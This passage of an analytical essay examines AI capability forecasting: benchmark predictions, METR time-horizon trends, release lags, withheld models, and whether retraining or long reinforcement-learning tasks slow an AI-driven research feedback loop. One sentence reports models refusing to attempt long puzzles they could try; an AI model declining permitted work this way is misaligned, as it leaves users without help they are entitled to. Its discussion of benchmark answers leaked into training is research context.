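Before making those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tested both predictors on 38 older models, mostly open ones, with public scores on six benchmarks. They tried three methods with each predictor. One predicted the benchmark score directly. The other two used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then converted it to a score with an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go below zero or above 100%. For the general measure, one used the model's Arena rating, which comes from users' votes, and the other used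 the single number that best summarised the model's scores on the other benchmarks.

They sorted the models by date into four groups and used each method to predict each later group from all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
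| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute on both two-step methods and slightly worse on the direct one. Among frontier models, a straight-line fit on each predictor explained more than 91% of the variation in the general measures. But in a separate direct test on all models, not only those at the frontier, release date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute. That makes sense, because a small model and a huge one can come out in the same week, so a release date is informative mainly about the best model of its time.

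Some of the test periods were only two months long, so we can learn little from the results about forecasts a year ahead. The real forecasts are a better test. For these, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Arena rating, then used Arena rating to predict benchmark score.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
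| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The first two rows assume that the model works through carefully tuned software. With simple software, the January forecasts were 54% and 55%.

The SWE-bench forecast was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the forecast for January. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4% of those audited, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. A model can therefore score above about 84% only by passing some of these faulty tests. That is easier if it saw the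 answers in training, so a score of 90% would be poor evidence that the forecast was right about skill.

The other two forecasts look too slow. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, although it counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. The evidence for RE-Bench is indirect. METR treats RE-Bench tasks as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about that long. It estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the model should match people on slightly more than half of typical eight-hour tasks. That suggests expert level about ten months before the forecast date, but the horizon estimate is very uncertain and is based on all of METR's tasks, not only those in RE-Bench.

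Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning techniques of 2024. A release-date trend can reflect such techniques only after enough models that use them have come out.

### METR's trend line

The best-known chart of this kind is METR's. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon:

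log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

The doubling time is log 2 ÷ β. For frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

METR calculated the confidence interval by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them 10,000 times, but treated the release dates as exact. It used the day the developer first announced the model as the release date, while Pimpale and colleagues used the day of its official public release. For o3, those days were 117 days apart, which is more than half the doubling time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available to test, so METR tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the original models' dates.

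In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The table shows the doubling times in days. The last column converts the doubling times from the enlarged set into yearly growth.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17x |

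The forecast depends heavily on the starting year. A forecaster who uses the 89-day figure expects almost five times as much growth in a year as one who uses the whole series. METR gave no confidence interval for the 89-day figure. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own estimate of the recent trend because it rested on only seven models.

Changing the tasks also made the line much steeper, even though no release date changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Costa compared the two sets of results for seven models and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's new figures, so the new tasks can account for most of the revision.

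### Limits of the task suite

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so its apparent leap could be a statistical artefact. At 89 days per doubling, that range covers almost 11 months of progress, so an error of a few weeks in the model's date matters little by comparison.

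A forecast from January 2026 shows how hard such noise is to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Opus 4.5 then held the record with about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimate of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, but she didn't take the 12 hours literally. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is almost exactly the estimate for Opus 4.5.

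The slope is more reliable than the individual points. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, which moves the whole line up without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The post is an individual's reanalysis with code written mostly by AI, and it couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the slope.

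Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a similar doubling time, about six months, by a different method. They took tasks from several benchmarks, inferred the difficulty of each task from which models could solve it, and used the best model from each two-month release window. They converted difficulty into hours using METR's human times, so the agreement is only partly independent. Costa found a wider dependence on METR, whose programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit.

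Equal steps on the chart can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This difference makes the recent acceleration more striking. Horizons grew from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 with o1 in 21 months, mostly within the range where difficulty barely changes. They then grew another eightfold in the 11 months to Opus 4.5, even though those gains were harder to make.

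METR's original tasks are tidier than most real work because computers can grade them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A 12-hour horizon would imply success on well over half of those tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that the charts greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice, and that the overstatement is growing.

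METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update found continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

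### What a changing lag does to the slope

Even a perfect measure of capability would give the wrong slope if the time between the end of training and release were changing. Suppose capability grows steadily with the date when training ends:

capability = c + bT

Here T is the training-end date in years, b is the true slope, and capability is on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line, such as the logarithm of the time horizon. The developer releases each model after a lag that starts at L₀ and shrinks by a years for every year of training-end dates. The release date R is then:

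R = T + L₀ − aT = L₀ + (1 − a)T

Solving for T and substituting it into the first equation gives:

capability = c + b(R − L₀) ÷ (1 − a)

The slope against release date is therefore b/(1 − a), which is steeper than b whenever the lag is shrinking.

If the lag falls from seven months to two over three years, a is 5/36, or 0.139. The measured slope is 1/(1 − 0.139) = 1.16 times the true one, so progress looks 16% too fast and a true doubling time of 131 days appears to be 113 days. This happens because the first model comes out seven months after its training ends and the last comes out two months after, so the public sees 36 months of progress in 31 months.

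If the lag instead grows from two months to seven over the same period, progress looks slower than it is. The public sees 36 months of progress spread over 41 months, so the 131-day doubling time appears to be 149 days.

If the lag is constant, a is zero and the slope is correct, but the whole line shifts right by L₀, so its level is wrong.

For long forecasts, an error in the slope is worse than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Mistaking a doubling time of 131 days for 113 puts the same eight doublings 144 days too early, and every further doubling adds 18 days to the error.

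The fall in the lag from seven months to two roughly matches the change from GPT-4 to recent models, though the known lags are measured from different events and show no steady decline since late 2024. The bias also has a limit, because the lag can't fall below zero. Once the lag stops shrinking, the apparent doubling time rises from 113 days back to 131, which a forecaster could mistake for a slowdown.

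Shrinking lags can't explain the acceleration in METR's data. To make a true doubling time of 196 days look like 89 days, the lag would have to shrink by 0.55 years every year. Over two years, it would have to shrink by 13 months, which is longer than any documented lag.

Lags also differ from one model to the next, and random differences make the slope too shallow. The fitted slope is the true one multiplied by:

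variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of the lag)

If the lags between the end of training and release have a standard deviation of two months, and training-end dates are evenly spread, the fitted slope is 1% too low over six years of data and 8% too low over two. The error is therefore larger for forecasters who fit only recent models to catch a change in the trend early.

### Models that never reach the chart

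Changing lags misplace models on the chart, and withheld models are missing from it entirely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluates public models. If a developer improves its best model by 15 ECI points a year but releases nothing for six months, the public record stays flat for that period and then jumps by 7.5 points. Anyone who fitted a line just before the jump would wrongly infer that progress had slowed.

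A pause in training, like those of 2026, can leave the same gap in the chart as a release hold, but it also delays progress. Release dates alone don't distinguish the two. The next public model should catch up to the earlier trend at once after a release hold, but it may not after a training pause.

METR was able to look behind the gap at one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the organisation access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this included three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. All three are better than any public model, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

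Including unreleased models raised the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. An earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times the previous rate. METR estimated 1.9 times for the period since October 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to the newer, unreleased models. Thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

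The statistical evidence does not firmly support that conclusion. METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the earlier estimate of 1.7. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

Adding unreleased models to a chart can also introduce an error if the chart mixes two kinds of date. Suppose every model is released two months after its training ends, and a forecaster plots public models by release date and unreleased ones by the date training ended. Twelve months of progress would then appear to take only ten where the two groups meet, a spurious speed-up of 20%. That is too small to explain a doubling of the rate, but it is as large as the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

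### What a training-end date would add

A forecaster who knew when training ended could plot capability against the date the developer achieved it, rather than the release date. The lag between the two dates would no longer affect the slope, and comparing them would show whether a gap between releases came from slow development or from a decision to wait. Knowing the month is enough, because placing the model in the middle of it is wrong by at most about 15 days.

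Developers often keep training a model after its first release, so they would have to say which version they mean. The most useful date is when they last changed the tested version's weights. An updated version would then get its own date and score.

Developers know these dates and could publish them in the system card when they release a model. The dates would be of little use to rivals by then, whereas publishing them earlier could reveal when the model is about to launch. Outside evaluators with enough access could also publish them if the developer agrees. Anthropic could have redacted anything non-public from METR's report, but the published version gives the months for Anthropic's three unreleased models.

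Governments could also require disclosure. OpenAI says AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Training-end dates would fit naturally into such a rule, though OpenAI doesn't mention them. A rule that applied only to released models would correct the lag but not the selection problem, since an unreleased model has no system card. To fix both, developers would also have to report dates and scores for their best internal models, perhaps after a delay of several months.

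## Does training time limit the speed of progress?

Training-end dates would show how long developers wait to release models after training, but not whether training itself slows progress. There are two arguments that it does. First, even if AI systems learn to do AI research, developers would still have to train new models to benefit from many of the discoveries. Second, as developers teach models to do longer tasks, each practice attempt takes longer. Both effects are real, but the first would matter most if AI progress suddenly became many times faster, and the second has not yet caused a visible slowdown.

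### Retraining in a feedback loop

Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, it could improve AI software (algorithms, data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power). This would make it a better researcher and speed up the next improvement. But if a new model takes three months to train, many improvements can't speed up research until training ends.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much the wait for retraining matters. Davidson starts with a feedback loop that needs no retraining and estimates that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. He thinks this number, N, could be as low as two or higher than ten. The lower N is, the faster progress accelerates.

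He then adds training as a second stage that follows the research. To double the overall pace, a developer now has to halve the time for both stages. Five software doublings halve the research time, and a sixth halves the training time. A developer would normally use a twofold gain in training efficiency to make a more capable model, but here it uses the gain to train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time. Retraining therefore raises N from five to six.

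To see what that does to the timing, let S be the level of software and D its doubling time at the start. If the pace doubles every N doublings, then:

dS/dt = (ln 2 ÷ D) × S^(1 + 1/N)

The solution goes to infinity after N × D ÷ ln 2. Real software would reach some limit first, but in the formula the length of the acceleration is proportional to N. Raising N from five to six makes it 20% longer. If N were one, retraining would raise it to two and double the length. Retraining therefore matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

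### The toy model

Davidson also built a toy spreadsheet model, which gives a much larger delay. It starts when a developer finishes a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP and has AI that can do all AI research. Software is then doubling about once a month, which he puts at roughly ten times today's pace. The developer uses half of its training chips to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. In the version without retraining, all the chips go to research and each improvement takes effect immediately.

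Retraining has little effect at first, because the new training only adds to 100 days of work already done. Total effective training compute is 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (Davidson's text gives 100-fold for day 200, but his table gives 13-fold.)

The table below shows how many months software takes to go to infinity for different values of N.

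| N | Doubling time at the start | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

For the 30-day runs, Davidson describes N differently, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. This seems to be a slip, because the formula above with his original definition gives 8.7, 5.2, 3.2 and 1.1 months without retraining, close to his results.

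In the toy model, retraining makes the acceleration take about three times as long after a 100-day run and about twice as long after a 30-day run. The theoretical rule predicts only 23% to 67% longer for the same values of N. Davidson attributes the gap to different assumptions about the years before full automation. In the theory, developers shorten their runs as software progress speeds up, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times faster. In the toy model, runs still take 100 days when full automation arrives. The theory is therefore better suited to a gradual change, while the toy model is better suited to a sudden one.

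The toy model also adds to the delay by giving half the chips to retraining, so cumulative research takes about 60 days to double instead of 30. By the formula, doubling D doubles the length of the whole acceleration. That is as large as the entire slowdown in two of the three cases with a 30-day run. An even split may be unrealistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If retraining took a similar share, it would leave far more chips for research than the toy model does.

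### Would runs get shorter in time?

So far, training runs have not shortened as the theory assumes. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, which should have halved the length of a run. But Grok 3's 90-day run in early 2025 was about as long as GPT-4's, and reinforcement learning has since added to total training time. Developers would have a stronger reason to shorten runs if progress sped up a lot. If algorithms improved at ten times the rate Epoch assumed in 2025, the economic limit on run length would fall from 8.6 months to about one month.

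Whether they could do so is another question. Davidson assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips, and warns that retraining could slow things down much more if they can't. Suppose a 90-day run consists of a million updates to the model, each of which has to wait for the one before. That allows 7.8 seconds per update. Halving the run five times would leave 0.24 seconds. If passing data between chips meant that no update could take less than a second, the run could never be shorter than 11.6 days, however many chips the developer had. A better algorithm would help only if it needed fewer updates or made each one faster. (These numbers are invented.)

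Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extends this problem from training to research as a whole. Experiments also contain steps that must happen in order, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. Tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the number of researchers that a project can use at once. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers what happens if these tools improve at different speeds:

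- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models still hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. Until someone does this, the sixth doubling in Davidson's theory is probably a lower bound on how much training time slows progress.

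### Frequent releases and shared base models

In Davidson's theory, research and training happen one after the other, with three months of training and one to two years between frontier models. OpenAI's last major generation fits that description, since GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5. Suppose 90 of those days went to training and 302 to research. If AI made the research ten times faster and the training run stayed the same length, the next generation would take 120 days, which is only 3.3 times faster. For the whole cycle to be ten times faster, the training run would also have to shrink to nine days.

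In practice, research continues while a model trains, as Davidson acknowledges. If the two overlapped completely, the next generation could arrive after 90 days, 4.4 times faster than before. But the gap between generations still couldn't be shorter than the training run, and discoveries made during a run may come too late for the model in training.

Training time still limits progress when overlapping projects produce frequent releases. A discovery that requires new pretraining can't be used in a released model until a full run finishes, even if the company releases three other models in the meantime.

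The limit weakens when an improvement can be applied to an existing model, as it was for DeepSeek's R1. If post-training took 30 days in the example above, the next model could be ready in 60 days instead of 120. Davidson left such gains out of his analysis, along with techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. He says they could allow very rapid progress without retraining from scratch.

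How far developers can improve an old base model is disputed. *Why is AI still scaling?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, argues that pretraining limits what a model can do and reinforcement learning only helps it reach that limit. It claims that GPT-5.2 had a newly pretrained base and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did not, but gives no source. GPT-5.1's failure to beat GPT-5 on Epoch's index is consistent with the idea that an old base can only be improved so far. But Epoch estimates that the reasoning techniques of 2024 improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. So an old base can probably improve a great deal when someone discovers a new way to post-train it, and much less between such discoveries.

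### Later estimates of the feedback loop

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes the N + 1 rule in a larger simulation. The simulation starts with AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed, and software improvements eventually become harder to find as they approach a limit. The table gives the chance that several years' worth of AI progress, measured at recent rates, happens in a much shorter time.

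| Progress | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, retraining seems to make rapid progress slightly more likely. Some of the difference is chance, since another set of simulations without retraining gave 57% and 18% in the first two rows. The rule also works in reverse, so when progress slows, developers can let runs get longer again, which makes the slowdown more gradual. Progress slows from the start in about 40% of the simulations, and later in many of the others.

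The simulation tests how retraining affects the acceleration of progress, but not how much it reduces the initial speed, because Forethought had already allowed for training time when it estimated that speed. Its estimate ranges from two to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of eight.

The paper also shows how Davidson gets a figure of five for N, the number of times software must double for the pace of progress to double. N equals 1/[p(1 − 1/r)], where p measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work in parallel, and r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, N is 5.6, which the paper rounds to five. But the paper's median for r is only 1.2, which gives an N of 20 with the same p. Retraining would then make the acceleration only 5% longer, but the acceleration would be so gradual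 that other limits would probably matter first.

Both papers begin after AI has taken over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They conclude that it probably isn't yet. Their condition is:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

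Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch's index and put the last term at about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%.

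The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also roughly doubles research productivity, because improvements keep getting harder to find. At 9% a point, a doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive. AI can still speed up its own development, but the acceleration would fade without more people or chips.

Both percentages are uncertain. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported about four times. The effect also seems to be growing.

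The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. It corresponds to a return to research of about one, which would be right if both grew threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when post-training is included. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. So the data don't rule out a loop that already sustains itself.

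Training time doesn't appear in their condition because in their equations better algorithms improve capability immediately. A fixed delay for training wouldn't change the threshold, but it would slow any acceleration beyond it. This agrees with Davidson's conclusion that retraining delays a feedback loop but doesn't stop it.

A shortage of chips for experiments could limit progress more than training time does. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether extra research labour can make up for limited computing power. It can in one version of the analysis, but not in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that second version, a huge increase in AI researchers would achieve much less without more chips.

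### Longer tasks and slower practice

Reinforcement learning could slow progress even if AI never automates research. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why progress had stayed fast despite two reasons to expect a slowdown. First, as tasks get longer, a model may have to do days' worth of work before anyone can grade it, so each unit of computation produces less feedback. Second, developers had increased reinforcement-learning compute enormously between GPT-4 and o3 and could not repeat that increase right away.

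The table below shows how task length affects 30 days of training. In this invented example, the developer has enough chips for 10,000 attempts at a time and updates the model after each round.

| | One-hour task | One-day task |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in 30 days | 720 | 30 |
| Graded attempts in 30 days | 7.2 million | 300,000 |
| Computation per attempt | 1 unit | 24 units |
| Simultaneous attempts needed for 7.2 million | 10,000 | 240,000 |

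Running more attempts in parallel solves part of the problem. With 24 times as many chips, the developer could get 7.2 million grades on the one-day task too. But each grade would still take 24 times as much compute, and the model would still have only 30 chances to learn from one round before trying the next. A larger round makes each update more reliable, but the developer still has to run another round to see how the updated model behaves.

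The developer could update the model every hour by staggering the attempts. But the model would then change 24 times during a day-long attempt, so the developer would be improving the current model with evidence from an older one.

The number of training rounds that fit in a run depends on how long each task takes the model. If a model works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person a full working month (167 hours) takes the model about 33 hours, and a 90-day run has time for about 65 rounds. So the number of rounds isn't an immediate obstacle even for month-long tasks, as long as a computer can grade the results.

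The compute needed per attempt matters sooner. METR estimates that the time horizon of models since 2023 has grown 6.9-fold a year. If practice tasks lengthened at the same rate and reinforcement-learning compute grew fivefold a year, a developer could run 28% fewer attempts each year. But if the developer also got three times as much out of each unit of compute each year, the number of attempts, counted at today's efficiency, would more than double. The threefold rate comes from pretraining, and nobody has published a comparable one for reinforcement learning.

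Goedecke suggests in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that efficiency gains of this kind may explain why progress has stayed fast. He argues that fixing bad mistakes can matter more than clever ideas, and repeats a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. He also thinks models may have gained persistence as well as intelligence. In one well-known test, models failed long puzzles because they saw how many steps were needed and refused to try, and Goedecke guesses that practice on longer tasks taught later models to keep going. If so, long tasks teach something that short ones can't, even though they give less feedback per hour.

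Goedecke also says people find it hard to judge whether models are still getting smarter at the same rate, now that the models are close to human level. That is a fair point about general impressions, but benchmark scores don't depend on those impressions, and reasoning models have kept improving at a steady rate on Epoch's index.

*Why is AI still scaling?* attributes more of AI progress to pretraining, data and better coding tools. If that is right, slower reinforcement learning would affect only part of that progress. But on Epoch's index, non-reasoning models have improved less than half as fast as reasoning models, so better pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

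Developers can also give a model feedback before it finishes a task. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) discusses critics and bootstrapping among the techniques for training on long tasks. A critic is a second model that predicts future rewards, and bootstrapping uses those predictions in place of results that haven't arrived yet. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects leading developers to keep using variants of a method that includes a critic, although many open-source projects leave out the critic to save memory. A poor critic would reinforce the wrong behavior, so this approach only helps if the critic can predict success partway through a task.

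Training is hardest to speed up when success depends on events outside the computer. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss travel-booking agents and self-driving cars, which have to encounter real failures before they can learn from them. A developer can test a thousand booking agents at once, but if a trip is two weeks away, it takes two weeks to find out whether the booking worked. People may also refuse to be test subjects while an agent still makes mistakes, which delays testing. Faster chips and better training code don't shorten either delay.
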